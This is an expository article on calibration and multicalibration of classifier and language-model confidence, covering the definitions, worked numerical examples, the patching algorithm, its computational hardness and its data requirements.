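# Multicalibration of model confidence and the prediction of a model's own errors

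## What does a model's confidence tell us, and what can it hide?

Many machine-learning models attach a probability to each answer they produce. A medical classifier may label a scan "no tumour" with probability 0.93, and a language model may answer a trivia question and give a score for how likely the answer is to be right. People use these probabilities to decide which answers to act on and which to check. Calibration is the standard test of whether the probabilities are reliable enough for this. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 should be right. Multicalibration is a stricter test that requires calibration within many subgroups of inputs at once. Since 2025, researchers have linked it to the practical question of whether a second model can predict the first model's mistakes better than the first model's own probabilities do.

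### Confidence, correctness and loss

A classifier is a model that assigns each input x to one of several classes. In the simplest case there are two classes, labelled 0 and 1. In a spam filter, for example, 1 might stand for spam. The model computes a predicted probability p(x) that the label is 1, and it answers 1 if p(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Its confidence s(x) is the probability it assigns to its own answer, which is the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x). An email with p(x) = 0.2 gets the answer "not spam" with confidence 0.8.

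When there are more than two classes, the model computes a probability for each, and its confidence is the largest of these. Language models that write free text have no short list of classes, so developers measure confidence in other ways, such as asking the model for a number, or sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how well they agree.

Correctness, r, is 1 if the answer matches the true label and 0 if it does not. A loss is a penalty for a bad prediction. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, 1 − r, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average over many inputs is the error rate.

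Using s(x) to predict r turns any classification problem into a yes-or-no forecasting problem, however many classes it has. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) note that this simplification can hide errors, because the confidence in the top answer can be calibrated while the probabilities of the other classes are wrong.

### Calibration and the probability behind it

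A model is calibrated if, for every confidence value v that it uses,

P(r = 1 | s(x) = v) = v.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain that if a model is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They measured how far a model falls short of this with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the model's predictions into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The error was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the network's confidence was well above its accuracy.

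Calibration constrains only the average over all inputs that share a confidence value. It does not require s(x) to equal q(x) = P(r = 1 | x), the true probability of being correct on a single input x. Perez-Lebel and colleagues list the belief that it does as a common confusion. In their example, a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could still consist of one half in which everybody is ill and another in which only 20% are.

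Nobody observes q(x), because a test set holds only one outcome per input, a 0 or a 1, and a single outcome is very weak evidence of the probability that produced it. If an exam question has one right answer and the model always responds to it the same way, complete knowledge of the question and the model would determine r, leaving nothing to chance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines the true probability relative to the information available to the algorithm. A more detailed description of the inputs can move q(x) closer to 0 or 1 without any change in the world.

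It is also easy to be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Meteorologists noticed this problem early, and the measure most used to address it comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, here the average of (s(x) − r)², so lower is better. Brier's original formula sums the squares over both classes, rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and gives twice the value of the version now usual for yes-or-no outcomes. Brier applied it to ten actual forecasts, covering ten occasions with rain on three of them. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 0.3, which is calibrated because it matches the frequency of rain, would have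 scored 0.42.

The score has a useful decomposition. For an input with confidence s and true probability q, the expected squared difference is

(s − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the error in the stated probability, and it disappears only when s = q. The second comes from chance, and no forecast can remove it. A forecaster who wants a low score therefore does best to state an honest estimate of q. Brier wanted a score with this property so that it would not reward hedging. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that an evaluator can compute the total but not how much each term contributes, because that requires knowing q. A poor score may mean that the outcomes are close to coin flips, or that they follow a pattern too complex for the model to have captured.

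### Two groups behind one number

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.8. It gets 450 of the 500 questions in group A right and 350 of the 500 in group B. We assume that nothing else about a question affects the chance that the answer is right, so q(x) is 0.9 throughout A and 0.7 throughout B.

| Inputs | Confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Brier score |
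|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.10 |
| Group B | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.22 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |

Overall, the model is perfectly calibrated. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and 800 of its 1,000 answers are right, so its expected calibration error is zero. But its confidence is too low for group A and too high for group B. These errors cancel because the groups are the same size and the gaps between confidence and accuracy are equally large.

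The problem does not show up in the Brier score either. Of the 0.16, the squared gap between 0.8 and the true probability contributes 0.01, and chance contributes the other 0.15. (The literature calls the 0.01 a grouping loss, because it comes from grouping unlike inputs under one confidence value.) A different model, whose every answer has a 0.8 chance of being right, would also score 0.16. Its gap is zero, and its chance term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Someone who has only the confidences and outcomes cannot tell the two models apart, however many questions there are.

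Suppose a firm requires a human to check any answer with less than a 0.75 chance of being right. If the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, the firm checks none of them, although it should check all 500 in B, which contain 150 of the 200 errors. Confidence that is too low can also do harm. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. This prediction is perfectly calibrated on that community, but it harms the members who would almost certainly have repaid.

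### Why adjusting the score does not help

The usual remedy for bad confidence values is recalibration, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its confidence using a correction fitted on fresh labelled data. Guo and colleagues compared several such methods. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy found in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter logistic curve to the model's raw output. Temperature scaling divides the raw outputs by one fitted number before they become probabilities, which doesn't change the model's answers. These corrections can be very effective against an overall bias. On the image network with the 16.5-point error, temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.3 points.

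In the example there is no overall bias to remove. A correction that uses only the confidence is a function g, and because all 1,000 questions have confidence 0.8, it gives them all the same new value, c = g(0.8). The remaining gap is 0.9 − c on A and 0.7 − c on B, and no choice of c makes both zero. Setting c = 0.9 would remove the gap on A but double it on B. The average squared gap is (c − 0.8)² + 0.01, which is smallest at c = 0.8, so the best correction of this kind is to change nothing, however much calibration data is available.

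(Temperature scaling fits this description exactly when there are two classes. With more, it uses the model's whole list of probabilities, so two inputs with equal confidence can come out slightly apart, but the single fitted number still carries no information about which group an input belongs to.)

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open language model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and used the agreement among repeated answers as its confidence. Across everyone together, accuracy followed confidence closely. When they split the results by nationality, the match was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very bad for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Their estimate of the grouping loss, which is a lower bound, was still only about 0.002 out of a Brier score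 of 0.114. Because this loss is averaged over everyone, it can be small even when confidence is severely wrong for some groups.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) contains a closer match to groups A and B. Fedorova and colleagues examined answers by the language model Qwen3-8B to computer-security questions where its confidence was between 70% and 80%. Average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. They then separated the answers by the reasoning the model had written beforehand. Accuracy was 50.0% where that reasoning weighed several plausible options and 90.6% in the remaining answers, yet average confidence was about 76% in both sets. These confidence scores had already been corrected topic by topic. The sets are small, with 53 answers in the more accurate one and, judging from the percentages,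 34 in the other. A difference of 40 points is still hard to attribute to chance, but this is one case that they chose as an illustration.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) reports a broader search that shows how common the pattern is. The method learned from the data, without predefined groups, which inputs had similar calibration errors. It marked out a region of overconfidence and a region of underconfidence, and compared the worse of the two with the model's overall figure on held-out data. Across 12 language models and four benchmarks, 18 of the 48 combinations had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher in the worse region than overall, and in those 18 the region held 41% of the test inputs on average. Some of the other combinations were overconfident by about the same amount everywhere, which ordinary recalibration can handle. Isotonic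 regression and temperature scaling improved the overall figures, but their effect inside the regions was uneven, and they often worsened calibration on inputs where the confidence had been about right. All 12 were base models, without the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, so the proportions may not carry over to the systems most people use.

### Two questions

Anyone who knows about groups A and B can fix the example by reporting 0.9 on one and 0.7 on the other, but in practice nobody supplies the groups. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) observes that developers usually check calibration overall or within a few groups they defined beforehand. They don't check splits that no one thought of. Requiring calibration within every conceivable group would be too strict, because a group can be as small as a single input, and the model's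 confidence would then have to equal q(x) exactly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration as an intermediate requirement, stricter than overall calibration but less strict than matching q(x) on every input.

The same information could instead be used to train a second model to predict the first one's errors, leaving the first model and its confidence unchanged. In the example, the first model's confidence implies a 20% chance of error on every question. A second model that could tell A from B would correctly put the chance at 10% on one and 30% on the other. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) asked when such a second model, which they call a loss predictor, can do better than the estimate implied by the first model's own probabilities.

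## What exactly does multicalibration require?

A model's confidence is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. No model trained on finite data can be perfectly calibrated in every group, so practical definitions allow some error. These definitions measure the error differently, and the choice of measure matters most for small groups.

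Researchers usually state the definitions for a predicted probability p(x) of an outcome y that is 0 or 1. The true probability that y = 1 for input x is q(x). For confidence, y is correctness r and p(x) is s(x).

### The original definition

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from a collection C of groups. They intend these to be groups whose members a simple program can identify from the input, for example by using a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. This excludes a group such as "the questions the model got wrong", because nobody can identify its members before seeing the outcomes.

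A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, after we set aside at most a fraction α of the group, every predicted value v satisfies

|v − average of q(x) over the remaining members with p(x) = v| ≤ α.

A predictor is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C. The tolerance α limits both the size of the error and the share of each group that can be excluded from the calibration requirement.

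Two inputs rarely get the same prediction, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a version that groups nearby predictions. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ and treats each interval as one level. A level is exempt if it holds fewer than αλ|S| members of the group. Since there are 1/λ levels, the exempt ones together hold less than a fraction α of the group.

With α = λ = 0.1 and a group of 1,000 questions, there are ten confidence levels. A level with fewer than 10 questions is exempt, so fewer than 100 questions are exempt in total. In every other level, average confidence must be within 0.1 of the average true probability. A model that meets this requirement and reports a single value for each level also meets the original definition with a tolerance of α + λ = 0.2.

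*Scaffolding Sets* (Burhanpurkar, Deng and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter version with no exemptions, so the gap must be at most α at every predicted value in every group.

### Weight functions

Later work often replaces groups with weight functions. A weight function c(x, p(x)) assigns each input a number between −1 and 1. Gollakota and colleagues define the multicalibration error of p over a class C of such functions as

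max over c in C of |E[(y − p(x)) c(x, p(x))]|.

To test one group at one confidence level, let c be 1 for the inputs in that group with that confidence and 0 for all others. The expectation is then the gap between accuracy and confidence on those inputs, multiplied by their share of all inputs. Because c can also be negative, a single function can give overconfident and underconfident regions opposite signs, so that their errors add instead of cancelling. If the expectation for some c is larger than α in absolute value, the multicalibration error exceeds α, and c is called a witness.

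How strict the condition is depends on what information c may use.

| Condition | What c may depend on |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The prediction p(x) only |
| Multiaccuracy | The input x only |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Either x or p(x), but not both in one function |
| Multicalibration | x and p(x) together |
| Representation-aware multicalibration | x, p(x) and further information, such as the model's internal activations or a doctor's notes |

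Multiaccuracy requires only that the average prediction in each group match the average outcome, which a very bad predictor can achieve. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Three fair coins are tossed, and the label is the side that at least two of them show. The predictor turns the third coin over and reports the resulting majority with full certainty. Groups may depend only on the first two coins. When those two match, the prediction is right. When they differ, the third coin decides the label, so the prediction is always wrong. The averages still agree, because the label and the prediction are each heads half the time. The predictor is therefore exactly multiaccurate but right only 50% of the time, while copying the first coin would be right 75% of the time.

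This predictor is badly miscalibrated, since heads comes up only half the time when it predicts heads with certainty. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that also requiring calibration over the whole population rules out such cases. If a predictor is calibrated and multiaccurate, answering "yes" whenever it gives a probability above 1/2 does at least as well as the best function in the class.

Calibrated multiaccuracy is still weaker than multicalibration. In the following invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, 250 for each combination of group and confidence level.

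| Inputs | Accuracy at confidence 0.6 | Accuracy at confidence 0.9 | Average confidence | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The model is multiaccurate, because average confidence equals accuracy in both groups. It is also calibrated overall, as the bottom row shows. But it is not multicalibrated, because confidence is off by 0.1 in every combination of group and confidence level. Someone who relied only on answers with a confidence of 0.9 would get wrong answers 20% of the time in group A, twice as often as the confidence implies.

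### Adding up the errors within a group

Another common form applies the expected calibration error to each group separately and takes the worst result. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses this version:

max over S in C of Σ_v P(x in S and p(x) = v) · |v − average of y over those inputs|.

Group A in the table has an error of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05. The weight-function form gives the same number if the class contains the function that is 1 on A at confidence 0.6, −1 on A at confidence 0.9, and 0 on B. Gopalan and Hu prove that, in general, the expected calibration error equals the largest value of E[(y − p(x)) b(p(x))] over all functions b with values between −1 and 1, because the best b takes the sign of the gap at each level. The two forms therefore agree exactly if the class contains, for each group, every pattern of signs across the levels.

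They can disagree if each weight function selects only one level. The multicalibration error is then the largest single term, which is 0.025 in the table, and the sum can be larger by a factor of up to the number of levels. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) finds the same factor in its analysis of a training method. Its error bound includes a term multiplied by the number of levels when each function selects one level, and the multiplier disappears when sign patterns are allowed.

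A model with large errors can therefore satisfy any definition that tests levels one at a time and measures error as a share of the whole population. For example, it could spread its predictions over 1,000 distinct values, each used for 0.1% of inputs. No single term could then exceed 0.001, however wrong the predictions were. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this by making the permitted error proportional to the number of inputs in the level, and the per-group sum prevents it by adding the terms.

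*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) brings these versions under one definition by writing each weight function as a product, c(x)·w(p(x)), where c determines the groups and w determines the kind of calibration. Allowing w to be any bounded function gives the expected calibration error, while requiring w to change gradually gives a smooth version. The smooth version has the advantage that a tiny shift in the predictions cannot change the error much.

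### What happens to small groups

All three forms impose the same condition when the tolerance is zero, provided the class of weight functions can select every group at every level. When the tolerance is positive, they differ greatly in how much calibration error they allow in small groups.

Suppose a group makes up 1% of all inputs, and the model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to its answers on that group but gets only half of them right. Under the original definition with α = 0.1, the gap of 0.3 is a failure. The weight-function and per-group forms multiply the gap by the group's share of inputs, giving an error of 0.003, which passes at a tolerance of 0.1 or even 0.01. The weighted error of a group this small can never exceed 0.01.

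The original definition has its own cutoff. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove their results for collections in which each group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population. If γ is 5%, the group in the example isn't in the collection, and its members are protected only as part of larger groups.

Converting between the forms weakens the guarantee. An α-calibrated group has a per-group error of at most 2α times its share of the population. Conversely, a per-group error of at most α²γ guarantees α-calibration on every group with a share of at least γ. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, that bound is 0.0001.

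*Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) argues, with good reason, that the guarantee should weaken as a group becomes rarer, because the data contain few examples of it. *MCGrad* (2025), which describes a multicalibration method for very large web systems, uses an intermediate standard. Its tolerance depends on how much a group's outcomes would fluctuate by chance, so a small group is allowed a larger gap than a big one. This is a sensible way to judge the evidence, but it doesn't make the gap less harmful to the people in the group.

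### Errors that cancel inside the groups

Even perfect multicalibration does not guarantee calibration on groups outside the collection, including when such a group is the overlap of two groups inside it. Suppose A and B now overlap and divide the inputs into four equal cells, and the model's confidence is 0.8 everywhere.

| | In B | Not in B | Both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
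| Not in A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Both rows | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The entries are accuracies. The model is calibrated overall, on A, on B, outside A, and outside B. But its confidence is 0.1 too low for inputs that are in both A and B, and off by 0.1 in each of the other three cells.

This is because expectation is linear. If E[(y − p(x))c] is zero for two weight functions, it is also zero for their sum and their difference, but it need not be zero for their product. The weight function for the overlap of A and B is the product of the functions for A and B. Adding the overlap to the collection solves the problem here, because sums and differences of the functions for A, B, the overlap and the whole population can select each of the four cells. But 20 overlapping groups can create more than a million cells, most of which would contain very little data. A class such as "all combinations of up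 to four attributes" is a compromise that includes many overlaps but not all of them.

A similar cancellation can occur when a weight function takes more than two values. Let b(x) be 0 for short questions, 1/2 for medium ones and 1 for long ones, and suppose that a quarter of the questions are short, half are medium and a quarter are long. Confidence is again 0.8 on every question, while accuracy is 0.9 on short and long questions and 0.7 on medium ones. The model is calibrated overall. The weighted error is also zero, because the contribution from medium questions, 1/2 × 1/2 × (−0.1), cancels the one from long questions, 1/4 × 1 × 0.1. Weighting by b can reveal a steady trend in accuracy with length, but not this dip on medium questions.

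Level-set multicalibration closes this gap by requiring the predictions to be right for each combination of a predicted value and a value of b. In the definition that Globus-Harris and Livni Navon give, the error is

Σ over v and u of P(p(x) = v and b(x) = u) · |v − average of y over those inputs|,

which is 0.1 in this example. It would not help with the four cells, because the functions for A and B take only the values 0 and 1, and the model is already calibrated both inside and outside each group.

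### What the condition does not promise

Multicalibration allows error rates to differ between groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 0.2 in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both. The first city's mayor could still complain that the forecaster was much more pessimistic about its sunny days, since they had been given a 0.8 chance of rain and the second city's only 0.2. They answer that nobody could have told those days apart from the rainy ones in advance. They also cite proofs that, outside of degenerate cases, no predictor can satisfy both calibration and this kind of balance between groups.

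Multicalibration also does not guarantee accuracy. Burhanpurkar and colleagues note that if none of the groups in the collection is related to the outcome, a predictor that gives everyone the population average is multicalibrated, just as a forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day can be calibrated.

For the same reason, the probabilities need not be right for individual inputs. How close they have to be depends on the class of weight functions. Since y averages to q(x) on each input, E[(y − p(x))c] equals E[(q(x) − p(x))c], which is at most the average distance between p(x) and q(x). It equals that distance when c is 1 wherever the prediction is too low and −1 wherever it is too high. Adding weight functions to the class can therefore raise the multicalibration error up to that distance, but never lower it. If the class contains every possible weight function, zero error means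 that p(x) = q(x) on essentially every input. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that this is impossible to achieve from a small sample.

A small class can be enough if it contains the right functions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* considers a sequence of inputs along which the true probability rises. Any fixed prediction is too high for inputs before some point and too low for inputs after it, so functions that switch sign once can detect every error. The paper constructs a small family of groups that approximates all of these functions, and proves that the average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities is at most a logarithmic factor larger than the multicalibration error.

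Burhanpurkar and colleagues observe more generally that if each group consists of all inputs with the same q(x), a model calibrated on every group has to predict q(x). In the group where q(x) = 0.7, for example, the outcome is 1 about 70% of the time whatever the model predicts, so the model has to predict 0.7. If q(x) is always a multiple of 0.01, there are at most 101 such groups. In the four-cell example, adding the single group "in both or in neither" would force the model to report 0.9 and 0.7 in the right cells. But finding these groups requires knowing q(x), so they try to approximate the groups by dividing up the internal representation of a neural network. They prove that this works if the representation captures what q(x) depends on, but acknowledge that it is generally impossible to tell from the data whether the attempt has succeeded.

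## How can one predictor be calibrated on many overlapping groups at once?

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a single predictor can be multicalibrated on any collection of sufficiently large groups, however many there are and however they overlap. Their proof is a procedure for building the predictor. It finds a group and a prediction level where the predictor is biased, patches the predictor there to correct the bias, and repeats until it finds no more.

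### The patching procedure

A slice is the set of inputs in group S that currently receive prediction v. Its share μ is the fraction of all inputs in it, and its bias Δ is its average outcome minus v. Given a collection of groups and a tolerance α, the procedure works as follows.

1. Estimate μ and Δ for every group and every level from labelled data.
2. Stop if |Δ| is at most α in every slice that is large enough to count.
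3. Otherwise, choose a slice that fails and add Δ to the prediction for every input in it.
4. Return to step 1 with the new predictions.

The original version starts by predicting 1/2 for every input, but patching can also start from a trained model's predictions. If the predictions are confidence values, the outcome is r, and patching changes the model's confidence but not its answers.

The return to step 1 is essential because a patch moves inputs to a new level, where they may join other inputs that already had that prediction. A patch to one group also changes predictions in overlapping groups.

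### Why the procedure stops

Progress is easiest to see in the mean squared distance between p(x) and the true probability q(x), which is the avoidable part of the Brier score. For a single input with error d = q(x) − p(x), adding Δ to the prediction changes the squared error from d² to (d − Δ)², a reduction of 2dΔ − Δ². Across the slice d averages Δ, so the average reduction is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². The slice holds a share μ of all inputs, so the patch lowers the overall squared error by exactly

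μΔ².

This holds whatever other groups the inputs belong to. A patch can worsen the calibration of another group, but it always lowers the total squared error, which cannot fall below zero.

The number of steps follows directly. If every prediction starts at 1/2, no true probability is more than 1/2 away, so the squared error starts at 1/4 or less. Suppose a slice counts only if its share is at least β. Each patch then removes more than βα², so there can be at most 1/(4βα²) patches. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' definition with levels of width λ, and groups that each make up at least a fraction γ of the population, the smallest slice that counts has a share of αλγ. The limit is therefore

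1/(4α³λγ).

With α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this is 50,000 patches in the worst case, where every patch is as small as the rules allow. A single patch that corrects a bias of 0.2 on a tenth of the inputs removes as much error as 800 of the smallest patches.

In practice, Δ must be estimated from data. If the estimate is off by η, the reduction is μ(Δ² − η²), so an estimate that misses by half of Δ still achieves three quarters of the full reduction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow for such errors and get a limit of the same order. If a level covers an interval of predictions, adding Δ may push some of them below 0 or above 1. Clipping these to 0 or 1 brings them closer to q(x).

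The same argument works for weight functions. If c is a witness with E[(y − p(x))c] = ε, adding εc to the predictions lowers the squared error by 2ε² − ε²E[c²], which is at least ε² because c² never exceeds 1. If ε exceeds α in every round, the procedure ends within 1/(4α²) rounds.

None of these limits depends on the number of groups, so one predictor is enough. The finished predictor is a list of patches. To compute a prediction for a new input, we start from 1/2, go through the list in order, and apply each patch whose group contains the input and whose level matches the current prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this program is only about 1/(α⁴γ) times as large as a program that tests membership in one group, even if the collection contains billions of groups.

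Multicalibration also requires almost no loss of accuracy, as measured by squared error. Suppose we have another model h, and for each value that h predicts, we add the group of inputs that receive that value to the collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a multicalibrated predictor can then have a mean squared error at most 6α above that of h. If its predictions differ a lot from those of h, its error must be lower.

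A practical objection to patching is that it uses labelled data that could have gone into training the model. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite experiments by Hansen and others in which, on some benchmarks, holding back data for patching gave worse multicalibration than methods aimed only at ordinary calibration. The proof guarantees that patching improves on the model it starts from, but that model may be weaker than one trained on all the data.

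### A repair that breaks another

In this invented example, the collection consists of A, B and the group of all inputs. A and B overlap and divide the inputs into four equal cells. The model starts with a confidence of 0.8 everywhere, which is right on average, but accuracy is only 0.7 in A and 0.7 in B. The mean squared distance between the model's confidence and the true probabilities is (0.2² + 0 + 0 + 0.2²)/4 = 0.02, so patching can remove at most 0.02.

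| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Error removed | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | | |
| Start | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | | 0.0200 |
| 1. Patch A at 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0050 | 0.0150 |
| 2. Patch B at 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 3. Patch A at 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 4. Patch everyone at 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |

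The first patch calibrates A but moves the "A only" cell from the correct value to a wrong one. Within A, one cell is now 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, and the errors cancel. The second patch corrects the cell that A and B share, which leaves "A only" as the only cell at 0.7. Its accuracy is 0.8, so A is no longer calibrated and needs another patch. After the third patch, A and B are both calibrated at every level, but the three cells at 0.8 have an average accuracy of 0.867. Correcting that makes "A only" and "B only" wrong again.

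Three of the four patches miscalibrated a group that had been calibrated, but all four reduced the squared error. Three more patches to predictions of 0.867, first for A, then for B, then for everyone, remove the remaining calibration error and bring the prediction in every cell to its true probability.

The outcome can depend on the order of the patches. With a tolerance of 0.08, the procedure would stop after the third patch, because the largest remaining bias is 0.067. Half of the removable error would remain, and confidence in the "Neither" cell would be 0.2 too low. If the second patch had gone to everyone at 0.8 instead, each remaining bias would have been 0.1, and the procedure would have reached the true probabilities in six patches. Two predictors can therefore satisfy the same multicalibration requirement but differ in accuracy.

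### How hard is it to find a violation?

Although the number of patches is limited, finding each one can take a long time. The procedure above checks every group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, about 63 million groups are defined by the values of exactly four attributes, and a computer can check that many. If a group may depend on any number of the attributes, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ groups, which is too many to check.

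A faster method would have to find a biased group without trying them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues treat this as a learning problem. They label each input at one prediction level with its residual, y − p(x), and label all other inputs 0. If a group has a large bias at that level, its indicator function correlates with these labels. The labels are very noisy. At a confidence of 0.8, each residual is either 0.2 or −0.8, while the group's bias may be only 0.05.

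A weak agnostic learner finds such a function. It receives inputs with labels z between −1 and 1. If some function c in the class has E[c(x)z] > ρ, the learner must return a function h with E[h(x)z] > τ, where τ is a smaller positive number. The learner is "agnostic" because it assumes nothing about how the labels arose, and "weak" because a slight correlation is enough. The function h does not have to belong to the class, so it may not correspond to any group in the collection, but adding τh to the predictions at that level still lowers the squared error by at least τ². A fast weak agnostic learner for a class therefore gives a fast way to achieve multicalibration on its large groups.

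Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse. Suppose we have a fast method for multicalibration and want to find a function that correlates with some labels z. We can train a multicalibrated predictor of z and take the sign of its predictions. If the labels in some group average well above zero, a predictor calibrated on that group must predict positive values for much of it, so the signs must correlate with the labels. A fast method for multicalibration would therefore give us a fast method for weak agnostic learning, which computer scientists regard as very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are collections of groups for which the running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

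The same connection appears for other requirements. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), independent work from the same period, links agnostic learning to the search for subgroups that a classifier treats unfairly by measures other than calibration. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that checking predictions over many classes for miscalibration is equivalent to agnostic learning, with only a constant-factor loss in the calibration error. The paper concludes that one form of multi-class calibration is hard to check, because agnostic learning is known to be hard for halfspaces, the sets of inputs where a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. For smoother forms, it turns existing learning algorithms into efficient checks.

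For a rich class of groups, any search that runs in reasonable time may miss violations, and this includes the boosting methods used in production, such as MCGrad. If a search finds a function that still correlates with the residuals on fresh data, the model is miscalibrated, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is multicalibrated. The hardness results concern the worst case, so an ordinary decision tree may still find the main violations quickly on a particular dataset.

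### Why the number of groups adds little to the data needed

The amount of labelled data depends on the number of groups much less than the running time does, because one sample can serve to test every group. Take a fixed predictor and a fixed weight function c. The quantity (y − p(x))c lies between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, its average over n examples misses the true value by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−nε²/2). With |G| functions, the probability that at least one average misses is at most |G| times as large. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

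n = 2 ln(2|G|/δ)/ε².

For ε = δ = 0.05, this means about 3,000 examples for one function, 8,500 for a thousand and 14,000 for a million. Each additional example shrinks the chance of a miss by a constant factor, so multiplying the number of functions by 1,000 always adds the same number of examples, here about 5,500.

This calculation requires the tests to be fixed before anyone looks at the data, but the slices that patching examines depend on the current predictions, which depend on earlier estimates from the same data. Drawing a new sample for every patch would solve this but use more data than necessary. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead add noise to the estimates to keep the procedure from overfitting the sample. They use methods from differential privacy, a field that studies how to limit what a computation reveals about any single data point. Their procedure needs about log|C|/(α^5.5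 γ^1.5) examples, where |C| is the number of groups.

We can also derive the logarithm more simply by counting the possible predictors. A predictor built from T patches is a list of T entries, each consisting of a group, a level and a shift. With K levels and shifts rounded to R possible values, there are at most (|C|KR)^T such lists. We can apply the calculation above to all of them at once, and the logarithm of their number is T log(|C|KR). The limit on T does not depend on |C|, so the data requirement still grows only with log|C|.

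### How the data needed grows with accuracy

In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* established how much data the best possible method needs in the worst case. It measures error by summing over levels within the worst group. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, multicalibration needs ε⁻³ examples to reduce this error to ε, while ordinary calibration needs ε⁻². Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data for multicalibration, compared with about 100 times for ordinary calibration.

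The number of prediction levels explains the difference. Ordinary calibration needs only one level, because a model can give every input the average outcome. A richer collection of groups can rule this out and force the model to use many levels. Rounding predictions to K levels can move them by up to 1/(2K), so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε levels. With one test for each group and each pattern of signs across the levels, there are |G| × 2^K tests, and the logarithm of that number is log|G| plus about 0.7K. Dividing by ε² gives a requirement of about

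(1/ε + log|G|)/ε².

The lower bound uses the previous section's sequence of inputs with rising true probabilities, where a small multicalibration error forces the predictions close to the truth. There are roughly m = 1/ε equally common inputs, and the exact size of each rise depends on a hidden code of about m bits, which can be recovered from accurate predictions. Each bit changes the probability by only about 1/m, so detecting the change takes about m² observations of an input. Each input makes up only 1/m of the data, so the total number of observations needed is about m³, or ε⁻³.

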